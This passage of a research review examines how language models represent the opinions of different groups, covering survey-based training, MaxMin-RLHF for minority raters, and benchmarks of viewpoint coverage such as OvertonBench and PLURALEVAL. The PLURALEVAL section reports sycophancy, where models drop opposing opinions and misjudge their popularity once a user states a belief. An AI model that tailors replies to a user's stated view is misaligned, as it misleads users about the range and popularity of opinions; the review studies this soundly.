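Before training, Llama 2 7B's answers were barely closer to the groups' answers than an even split across the options. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% compared with naming the group in the prompt. The paper claims a reduction of up to 46%, which is more than its reported distances support. Modular Pluralism, which learns from community texts and is designed to predict each group's most common answer, did worse than an even split, with a distance of 0.285.

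Learning the whole distribution of answers was important. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only each group's most common answer, its distance was 0.163. Starting from a base model also helped a little. The assistant version of Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.308 before training because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Training on SubPOP reduced the distance to 0.109, close to that of the trained base model.

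### New questions, surveys and groups

A model that predicts opinion is most useful for questions nobody has asked yet. The OpinionQA test covers some topics missing from the training surveys, and the gain varied by topic. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell by 67% on questions about trust in science but by only 24% on questions about guns, which no training survey was about.

Suh and colleagues also tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The distance there was 34% to 42% lower than with the best prompt, so the improvement isn't limited to Pew's style of question.

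The third test used groups not named in the training data, such as age groups, independents and very conservative people. For very conservative people, training cut Llama 2 7B's distance from 0.208 to 0.107. On average across these unnamed groups, training closed 43% of the gap between prompting and resampled respondents, compared with 47% for groups named in the training data.

Only the labels for these groups were new. The training data had no category for people over 65, but older people's answers still counted towards the results for Republicans, Protestants or men. The test shows that a model can apply what it has learned to a new description of people whose answers are already in the data, but not that it can predict the opinions of people no survey reached.

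After training, small groups still had the largest errors. Llama 2 7B's distance was 0.159 for Muslims and 0.094 for moderates. But Muslims were only 0.7% of the respondents in one typical Pew survey, and just resampling the same Muslim respondents gives a distance of 0.089, so much of the remaining error for Muslims may be sampling error.

More data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced about three-quarters of the improvement gained from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing Mistral's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data. At about 20 surveys a year, Pew would need more than 60 years to supply that much.

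### Has the model learned how groups differ?

A model's average error across groups can fall even if it learns nothing about how the groups differ. Suppose a model predicts 90% support for the damages charge whichever party group the prompt names. Its average error over the four groups in the Yale and George Mason survey is 30.5 points. If it learns to predict the national figure of 59% every time, the error falls to 21 points. This is a 31% improvement, almost as large as the smallest one in the SubPOP test, even though the model still makes the same prediction for every group.

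Suh and colleagues therefore also compared each group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. If the model uses the group names correctly, real Republicans' answers should be closest to the model's answers as a Republican. They should be further from its answers as a member of another group, and the distance should grow with the real disagreement between the two groups.

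Among real respondents, the closer two groups were in education, the more similar their answers were. Llama 2 7B's answers did not follow this pattern when the researchers only named the group. After training they did, even though four of the six education groups were absent from the training data. The trained model also reproduced the pattern for party and ideology. It did poorly on people who gave their race as "Other", a label that covers people with little in common.

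This is stronger evidence than a better average because it rules out simpler explanations. A model that has learned only the national figure gives the same answer in every role, so it can't show the pattern. A model that has swapped two parties can't show it either, and the divergence measure of Chae and colleagues can't detect that error. A model that caricatures groups could still show the pattern, since an exaggerated Republican may be closer to real Republicans than to anyone else, so researchers also need to check the distances. The paper shows the pattern in charts but doesn't summarize it in a single score. Training a second model on the same questions without group names would show how much of the improvement depends on the groups.

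### Correcting a model's predictions afterwards

Users of closed commercial models often can't retrain them this way. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrects the models' predictions without changing the models. It uses 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a 2018 global survey about science and health. A regression estimates the share of people who gave an answer from the share a model predicted. In the paper's example, a model predicts that 60% of people trust doctors and nurses a lot, when the real figure is 25%. From many such pairs, the regression can learn to lower predictions that are usually too high. The method then rescales the corrected shares to add up to one.

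Across 15 models, the correction raised the OpinionQA score (out of 100) by an average of 16.3 points on questions held back from training. Most of the gain came from predictions based on only five sampled answers, which are very rough before correction. For the five main models, when the prompt named no group, the correction raised the average score from 64 to 85 for these predictions and from 80 to 85 for percentages the models stated.

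Some corrections may have replaced the model's prediction with an even split. On the World Values Survey, the original scores of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large were up to 11 points apart. After correction, all three scored 82.2 for people on high incomes, 80.2 for middle incomes and 82.4 for low incomes. A regression that gave the model's prediction no weight and predicted the same share for every answer would produce these identical scores.

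The gains also differed by group. These scores are averages over the five main models, using stated percentages.

| Group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Moderate Americans | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Very liberal Americans | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
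| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The political groups' scores all rose by about three points, but nearly all of the gain came from OLMo 2 7B, the weakest model. For the other four models, no ideological group's score changed by more than two points. The models still matched very conservative people worst.

The prompts behind these results did not name a group, so each model made the same prediction for every group. The correction moved that prediction closer to some groups and further from others. Kambhatla and colleagues note that few of the differences were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test questions. They expect a separate correction for each group to work better, but didn't test this.

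### Learning from a few answers

*Group Preference Optimization* adds a small network to an unchanged language model. The network uses a group's answers to some questions to predict its answers to others. It is trained on many groups, so it learns how answers are related and can predict a new group's answers from a few examples. On average, the method beat the best alternative by 7.1% for 22 American groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries.

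The "preferences" in the method's name are survey shares, so an answer that 25% of a group chose gets a score of 0.25. The paper suggests that the scores could serve as the reward for further training, or for choosing among several replies. Either use could lose the disagreement that the scores record, since a system that always picks the highest score gives the group's most popular answer every time.

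Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning for many kinds of variation besides group opinion. They turned more than 40 sources into more than 90 tasks, including survey answers, chatbot ratings and random numbers. Each training example contains a description followed by several answers in random order, often all from one person. The model predicts each answer in turn. It has only the description to predict the first answer, so it does best when its probabilities match the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones as clues about the person.

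The researchers tuned three base models and tested them on seven new datasets. The tuned models matched the target distributions better than the original base models in 10 of 21 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The standard assistant versions did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21 cases. On GlobalOpinionQA, the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.270, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 for the base model after Spectrum Tuning. On a set of British opinions, however, tuning made almost no difference to any of the three models.

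When the researchers used the same method on tasks with a single right answer instead, the average divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111. Training only on questions with correct answers can therefore make a model worse at representing disagreement, even without any human preference ratings. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did worse than the assistants on general tasks and often did not follow instructions about length.

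### How pooled ratings fail a minority

Survey questions offer a few fixed answers, while a chatbot can write almost any reply. People can judge those replies directly by rating them. But a reward model trained on everyone's ratings together can reflect the larger group's preferences and not the smaller group's.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one group and 20 to another. They compare a reply in favour of the damages charge with a reply against it. People in the large group prefer the first reply 90% of the time, and people in the small group prefer the second 90% of the time. The first reply wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, so the pooled reward model gives it the higher score. If the model uses its scores to predict which reply each person prefers, its predictions are right 90% of the time for the large group and 10% of the time for the small one.

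*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. It varied the ratio of the groups and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
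| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss this problem, because weighting the 10:1 results by group size gives an average of 69%, the same as at 1:1.

The paper also proves that a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best model for a given group. The minimum shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, so it is greatest for small groups with unusual preferences.

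### The MaxMin objective and its cost

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π: min_g F_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model, F_g(π) is the average reward its replies receive from group g, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The method first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

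Adding a third reply to the damages example shows how this changes the result. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the charge | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Argues against it | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains both sides | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Maximising the average selects the first reply, while MaxMin selects the third. Under MaxMin, the small group gains seven points, the large group loses three, and the average falls from 8 to 7. MaxMin would make the same choice if the small group were only 1% of users, although the average would then fall from 9.9 to 7. It protects minorities by ignoring group size, so its choice depends heavily on how the groups are defined.

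The scores must also be comparable between groups. A reward model learns only the differences between replies' scores, so adding five points to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group appears worst off. Before using MaxMin, a developer has to decide what an equally good result for two groups would mean, and can't do so from the ratings alone.

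In experiments, results for the majority were only slightly worse. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's replies over the original model's. The table shows these win rates for the majority and then the minority.

| Pair of groups | Pooled reward, 1:1 | Pooled reward, 10:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
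| Second | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Third | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The 1:1 column is probably the fairer comparison, since the researchers say they learned the separate rewards from equal numbers of raters. MaxMin has an advantage of two to eight points over it for the second group in each pair. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

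None of these preferences were political, and some were easy to reconcile. In another experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Two people who want a chatbot to argue for opposite policies can't both get their way. A reply that explains both sides might satisfy them, but only if they value such a reply as much as the example assumes.

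### Do groups predict individual judgements?

Unlike most collections of ratings, the PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of chatbot replies to profiles of the raters. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses its own version of the data, with 20 demographic variables and about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 raters, or only about six ratings per person. No two people rated the same pair of replies, so researchers can't directly measure how often two groups disagree about the same pair.

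Profiles like these help only if the traits they record are related to people's judgements. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on six datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language, moral judgements and chatbot preferences. They compared demographic traits with a "value profile", a short description of someone's values that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote after reading some of that person's ratings. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings. The measure was how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error:

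information = loss without information about the person − loss with it.

The value profiles were more informative than demographics on four of the five datasets that had both. On the four largest datasets, they kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics usually made little difference, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

This is a serious objection to treating age, sex or race as a guide to what someone thinks, but it is weaker for political groups. On OpinionQA, sorting people into four groups by their value profiles predicted their answers better than sorting them by ideology, but the four groups largely matched the ideological ones. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the sorting method had no access to anyone's stated ideology. On toxic language, by contrast, the groups cut across every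 demographic category and mostly reflected how easily people took offence.

The comparison also favours value profiles because Gemini wrote them from the person's own answers to similar questions, which naturally predict later answers better than age does. A developer needs such answers to write a profile, while party and age are easy to ask about. Predictions were generally best when they used both value profiles and demographic information.

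A group's opinion distribution can be accurate even if group membership is a weak predictor of each person's views. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of a guess only from 50% to 55%. That ten-point difference is still real, and a model meant to represent the groups should reproduce it. The evidence on value profiles is a reason to avoid guessing one person's view from a group label, but a model can still report what share of a group holds each view.

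Value profiles predict less well where people will disagree. Sorensen and colleagues used the profiles to simulate groups of raters and estimated how often two raters would agree about each item. These estimates explained less than 20% of the variation in real agreement. Some of the shortfall is noise, since typically only about five people rated each item.

### Answers never offered and people never sampled

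Survey data has some gaps that no training method can fill. A conservative Republican might support charging fossil fuel companies only if the money went to the towns that suffered the damage, but a survey that offers only "support" and "oppose" doesn't record that condition. Two groups with different conditions in mind can produce identical percentages, and a model trained on those percentages cannot distinguish them. The percentages also leave out people's reasons, so a model trained on SubPOP could predict the percentages correctly and still give reasons that those people don't hold.

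Ratings have the same limit, because people can only judge the replies they see. If no reply mentions compensation for particular towns, nobody can show a preference for that idea. The reward model then has to predict how people would rate it without examples, and the language model may never write such a reply during training. MaxMin can only choose the fairest of the replies the model produces.

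People who don't answer surveys cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of voters never answer, and 59% of the rest support the charge. Support among all voters could be anywhere from 53% to 63%, depending on what the other 10% think. The survey data would be the same in every case, so training on them can't reveal the true figure. Survey weights help only if the people who answered think like those in their group who did not.

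## Does a single answer cover the viewpoints people hold?

A model can predict a group's survey answers accurately and still give a user a one-sided reply. To test a single reply for Overton pluralism, researchers need a list of the viewpoints people hold and a rule for deciding whether the reply covers each one. In the most thorough human test, eight models released by April 2025 covered an average of 39% of the viewpoints on a question, and about 28% on political questions. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers grouped people by viewpoint.

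### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced OvertonBench, a test in which people judge whether a model's reply represents their view. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions are political, on subjects such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 come from the PRISM dataset and cover subjects such as religion, work and family. About 60 people answered each question.

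For each question, participants did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read replies from eight models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool that finds groups of opinion in public consultations. Each group stands for one viewpoint. The program chose the number of groups separately for each question by trying many settings and keeping the one that separated the groups best. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A model's coverage on a question is

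coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

and its OvertonScore is the average over all the questions.

One question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six viewpoints, and the reply in the paper's worked example covers two of them. One is a call for stricter laws to reduce violence, held by about 61% of participants. The other is a mixed position that accepts some regulation but affirms gun rights, held by about 5%. Coverage is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and rises to about 0.66 if each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who hold it. OpenAI's o4-mini received these same scores on this question, while the other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

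The unweighted score gives rare and common viewpoints equal importance, as the formal definition of Overton pluralism does. The weighted score is more useful to someone most worried about leaving out a view that millions of people share. The choice depends partly on which viewpoints deserve to be included at all.

A big advantage of asking people about their own views is that nobody has to know every viewpoint in advance or decide what a conservative ought to think. Each participant only judges whether the answer includes their own opinion.

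### What the models covered

The table gives the scores for all 60 questions, adjusted for question difficulty. The researchers calculated the last two rows as reference points.

| | Unweighted | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Lowest, Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
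| Best of the eight replies for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Every model covered more than one viewpoint per question on average. But seven of the eight had a lower weighted score than a reply that satisfied only the largest group would have. The models often failed to represent even the most common opinion well enough to satisfy the people who held it.

The last row pools the replies, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it. Pooled coverage was 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were still missing. A single reply that combined all eight might not reach 0.69, because a person who felt fully represented by a short reply in favour of their side might feel less so if the same argument were one of eight. Taking the best of eight ratings also inflates the figure somewhat, since some ratings are high by chance.

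A perfect score of 1 may also be impossible to achieve. On the question about firing government workers, one reply would have to make people with each of 19 viewpoints feel mostly represented. Asking participants to rate a balanced answer written by a person would give a more realistic target.

The models did worse on the political questions, which make up only a quarter of the set, averaging about 0.28 on those 15 questions and 0.43 on the rest. The political questions also had more viewpoints, 9.6 on average compared with 7.1. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini led on politics with 0.36. Over the whole set, only Gemma's unweighted score differed from the average by more than chance would explain, so the overall ranking means little. People in another study considered o4-mini among the most slanted models, so a high score doesn't make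 a model seem neutral.

### How the groups and the cut-off affect the score

Results for single questions show how much depends on the groups.

| Question | Viewpoints found | Model | Viewpoints covered | Participants who hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | 4 | o4-mini | 1 | 80% |
| Climate policy | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 5% |
| Gay conversion | 13 | DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 82% |
| Russia as an ally | 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7% |
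| Diversity programmes | 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 2% |

On climate policy, o4-mini represented the majority who wanted carbon emissions regulated, and Llama 4 Maverick represented a small group concerned about the economy. Both get an unweighted score of 0.25. DeepSeek V3's reply on gay conversion satisfied four in five participants, but it scores only 0.15 because the rest formed many small groups.

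Only one person held the viewpoint in the last row. The program's settings allowed groups of one, and on questions with 15 or more groups, the groups averaged about four people. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, public support can make an answer reasonable, but one person in 60 is weak evidence of such support.

Small groups can also pass the cut-off by luck. Suppose every member of every group is equally likely to rate a reply 3 or 4. A group's average then reaches the cut-off of 4 only if everyone gives a 4. A one-person group counts as covered half the time, a three-person group one time in eight, and a group of 37 almost never, although people in all three are equally satisfied.

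This may explain why the models so often missed the largest viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups are noisier, but a large group's average is usually more stable than a small group's. More likely, large groups whose members disagreed about a reply averaged just below 4, while some tiny groups reached 4 by chance. The models weren't favouring minorities, since larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings, with a correlation of 0.25.

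Dividing the same people differently would change the unweighted score. If the program had split the supporters of stricter gun laws into two groups, and the reply had satisfied both, coverage would have been 3/7, or 0.43. If it had merged the four missing viewpoints into one, coverage would have been 2/3, or 0.67. The weighted score would be 0.66 in every case. Wu and Bodhwani likewise point out that under any method that gives perspectives equal weight, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

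Some evidence suggests that the groups reflect real differences of opinion. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, and disapproved of 6% and 38%, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers formed the groups from these same votes. A standard measure of how well the groups were separated averaged 0.38 out of 1, which the researchers call moderate.

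An earlier version of the study used much cruder groups. It had 100 participants and 30 political questions, and sorted people into liberal, conservative and neutral according to the stance they chose. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini scored highest in that version too, so its lead on political questions doesn't seem to depend on the finer groups, although its score does.

The researchers also tested how the rankings changed with cut-offs of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9. The top three models on the full set stayed the same, but about five of the 28 possible pairs of models typically changed order. A lower cut-off can raise a model's coverage but never reduce it, so the average of 0.39 partly reflects the decision to require a 4.

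The paper defines a viewpoint as covered when a majority of its holders feel represented, but it measures coverage by their average rating. If five holders rate a reply 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the viewpoint counts as missing because the average is 3.8, even though three of them feel fully represented. Reporting the share of holders who gave at least a 4 would follow the definition more closely.

### Can a model judge replace the participants?

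Recruiting 1,200 people for every new model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, predict the ratings participants gave on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave Gemini the participant's written view and ratings of the other seven replies.

Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70. Reading the reply and the person's opinion therefore improved the prediction only slightly over using the other ratings alone.

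The table compares each model's OvertonScore based on human ratings with its score based on Gemini's predictions.

| Model | Human ratings | Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
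| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between Gemini's results and the human ones, but the correlation between Gemini's eight scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The higher figure is an average over eight tests. In each test, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions and ranked all eight models again, so seven of the eight scores still came from people. This is a fair test of adding one new model to a ranking that people have already produced. Much of the disagreement between the two full sets of scores comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

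The researchers also checked whether Gemini predicted some people's ratings better than others'. They found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. Its average error differed significantly between supporters of different parties (p = 0.004), but party explained only about 0.15% of the variation in error, and the difference was not significant on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. Gemini is therefore about equally accurate for supporters of each party, though not especially accurate for any of them.

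An appendix uses Gemini to score three models released between July and November 2025. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of any model in the study. The older models' scores in this comparison appear to come from human ratings. Gemini's own scores for the original eight models ranged from 0.07 too low to 0.10 too high, and errors of that size could put Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 above o4-mini or in the middle of the table. Gemini 3 Pro's low score is harder to attribute to such errors, but people still need to confirm it.

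### Claims from crowd discussions

Researchers can also collect people's viewpoints from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PLURALEVAL. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 Reddit threads from communities about economics, politics and personal disputes. A language model breaks the comments into single claims, and a clustering program groups those that express the same opinion. Another model then checks which of these opinions appear in a chatbot's reply.

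The researchers found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing opinions. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who says fossil fuel companies should pay for climate damage may read fewer arguments against the idea than someone who asks about it without giving an opinion. OvertonBench's questions contain no information about the user, so its scores may overstate coverage in conversations where people give their opinions first.

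Revealing the user's belief also affected the models' estimates of what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two opinions had received more votes in a community about personal disputes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included the user's belief. A biased reply can therefore both leave out an opposing opinion and make it seem less popular than it is.

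PLURALEVAL prompts models to list possible opinions, such as ten views on a situation, in one reply. Such replies aren't typical of chatbot use. They show whether a model can name the viewpoints when a user requests them, but a model could do that well and still give a single view to someone who asks an ordinary question.

The matching step is another weak point. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 matches, and the model's judgments agreed with theirs 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes were matches between opinions on the same topic that differed in substance. For example, a lenient matcher might treat "oil companies have a responsibility to the climate" as covering both making them pay for past damage and taxing future emissions. The researchers argue that comparisons between models are unaffected because the same matcher scores them all. That is true only if the models write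 equally specific replies, since a lenient matcher is more likely to match a vague reply.

During the paper's public review, one reviewer pointed out that nobody had shown that people consider higher-scoring replies more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues answered that a person could judge overall coverage only by knowing all the viewpoints in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem because its participants need to know only their own views. Adding a question to PLURALEVAL takes only a new Reddit thread, but Reddit users aren't a representative sample of the public.

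### Recognising viewpoints in a text

To check whether an answer covers different viewpoints, a model must be able to tell them apart. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) test this skill in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 arguments on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a debating website that organises arguments for and against a claim. For each argument, they found similar Reddit comments and had GPT-4o rewrite the argument in five ways, using the comments as a guide to style and detail. This produced 3,810 passages of about 100 words each.

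The models had to count the distinct opinions in a text, match longer passages to the arguments they came from, and decide which side a mixture of arguments supported. They tended to count too many opinions, and they misread arguments that begin with a concession. For instance, "the companies sold a lawful product, but they should still pay for the damage" supports the charge, although its first half is a point opponents make.

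Both mistakes could affect an automatic coverage test. A judge that counts two wordings of one opinion as two viewpoints would give a repetitive reply too much credit, and a judge that misreads concessions would record support for the wrong side.

The dataset is partly artificial, since GPT-4o wrote all the passages. People who checked 100 of them gave average ratings of 4.9 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original argument and 4.4 for naturalness. The Reddit comments meant to make the passages more realistic scored only 3.3 for relevance to the topic. Some topics have little to do with politics, such as whether Marvel's fictional universe is better than DC's.

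### Summarising the left and the right

Sometimes a user supplies the viewpoints, for example by asking for a summary of several opinion articles. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) tests how well models do this. Its dataset, POLISUM, covers 907 issues from The Flip Side, a newsletter that collects commentary from the left and right and summarises each side in a sentence. For each issue, the models read about ten unlabelled passages, half from each side, and had to write both summaries. On the 2023 Hollywood strike, for example, the newsletter's summary for the left was about artificial intelligence threatening workers, while its summary for the right blamed the industry's troubles on leftist politics.

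Six political science students rated summaries by three models and by the newsletter. They judged whether each summary identified what the side was discussing, its attitude, how strongly it felt, how far its writers agreed, and their reasons. GPT-4o, which was new at the time, got higher average ratings than the newsletter on all five criteria. The biggest difference was for reasons, but GPT-4o's summaries were nearly twice as long, which left more room to explain them.

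Deas and McKeown nevertheless conclude that every model struggled to stay faithful to the intended side. Much of their evidence comes from automatic measures of factual consistency, on which the models scored far below a method that copied a sentence from the articles, but copying is bound to score well on such measures. Their automatic measures of a summary's attitude, subject and intensity also barely correlated with the students' ratings of individual summaries, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.09. The students' judgements are better evidence, and they were more favourable to GPT-4o.

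The analysis also found that the material the models selected depended on a passage's position, length and emotional intensity. A viewpoint could therefore get less space in the summary just because of where its article appeared in the prompt. Even a perfect POLISUM summary would cover only two viewpoints, and a single sentence on what "the right" thinks leaves little room for disagreement among conservatives.

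### Longer answers and training for coverage

Lake, Choi and Durrett found in 2024 that post-training led models to write longer replies, combining information that the base model had spread over several replies. Part of their evidence was how often replies to yes-or-no questions presented both sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider such questions too simple for a benchmark. A reply that explains the cases for and against stricter gun laws would pass a two-sided test but could still miss several of the six viewpoints they found.

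Developers can also reward a model directly for coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes training that rewards a reply for covering a set of reference perspectives and for keeping its viewpoints distinct. Without the reward for distinctness, a model could score well by rewording one argument several times. The trained models scored higher than Modular Pluralism and larger models prompted to give several perspectives. They also wrote much shorter replies than the untrained models did, so replies don't have to get longer to cover more viewpoints.

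These results come from automatic scoring, so they don't show whether people felt better represented. An earlier automatic test, in *Modular Pluralism*, used 3,132 situations, each with a list of relevant values, such as free speech in the case of taking down the web forum 4chan. A program then counted how many of those values the reply expressed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such lists don't come from people's actual viewpoints. They also tried a similar program early in their project but abandoned it because it failed on long texts and on sentences with more than one claim. The second failure is a serious problem here because a balanced reply often puts both sides in one sentence.

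### Viewpoints that nobody holds

A model can raise its coverage by adding more and more viewpoints, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints in a reply that people actually support. If H is the set of viewpoints people hold and M is the set in the reply, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where M ∩ H contains the viewpoints that are in both. Suppose people hold four viewpoints on charging fossil fuel companies. A reply that gives three of them and nothing else has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. A reply that gives ten viewpoints, including all four, has perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.4. Its reader would have no way of telling the four real viewpoints from the six invented ones.

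OvertonBench measures only coverage. A reply that satisfied every group on gun control but attributed an invented demand to gun owners could still score 1. The invented demand would disqualify it under Sorensen and colleagues' definition. PLURALEVAL can measure both coverage and invented claims, since its claims can be compared in either direction.

*Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares essays by people and models on the same contested questions, suggests that invented viewpoints are a practical problem. Without special instructions, the models kept making the same main argument, usually a hedged version of one a person had also made. Asking for more diverse essays recovered some of the other human arguments, but rarely the more distinctive ones. It also produced arguments that none of the human writers had made.

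Some people may still believe an argument that is missing from a small set of essays. The same difficulty affects any measure of validity. A random sample of 60 people has a 55% chance of including nobody who holds a viewpoint shared by 1% of the population. If the sample misses that viewpoint, a reply that includes it will get a lower validity score even though people do hold it. When a validity score is low, researchers should therefore look for people who hold the extra viewpoints before concluding that the model made them up.

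Both measures also depend on what counts as a viewpoint. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows this with book reviews. Gemini 2.5, writing reviews as a range of people, covered 98% of the topics in human reviews. All the models did considerably worse at covering perspectives, the combinations of opinions that individual reviewers expressed. Similarly, a political answer can cover jobs, prices and responsibility without describing a person who thinks the companies are responsible but opposes the charge because of its effect on prices.

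Grouping people or claims into categories always removes some detail. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids categories by comparing a model's output with individual human responses. This can reveal content that the model never produces, even when its output covers the general category. In politics, that content could include the experiences and examples that make an argument persuasive to its supporters.

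### No test for subgroups

None of these tests measures whether a reply covers the range of viewpoints within a party or another subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani looked for such a test in their review of 70 works up to October 2026. Twenty-nine works had both a clear pluralistic goal and a suitable human reference, and some were counted more than once, giving 38 entries. Only four entries concerned Overton pluralism, while 16 concerned steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism. All four Overton entries, including OvertonBench and PLURALEVAL, used a general population as the reference. The review found no Overton test for a country or a subgroup, though its search or criteria could have left one out.

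OvertonBench's comparison of parties measures how accurately Gemini predicts the ratings of each party's supporters, not how many Republican viewpoints a reply covers, so it doesn't fill this gap.

The difference matters because a reply can cover both sides of a national debate and still misrepresent people within each side. For example, the quarter of conservative Republicans who support charging fossil fuel companies might do so because they think people should clean up their own mess. A reply that argues for the charge only in terms of climate justice, and against it only in terms of free markets, would then not represent them. A national test with 60 participants could miss this because it might include only one or two such people.

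Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and collecting the viewpoints each group's members offer. Members would then say which viewpoints, including those from other groups, they consider relevant or defensible. Researchers could calculate coverage and validity separately for each group and see which viewpoints the groups share. A stereotype would earn no credit unless real members of the group supported it. Researchers could also use the results to check whether a reply attributes viewpoints correctly, for example by saying that both parties make an argument when they do.

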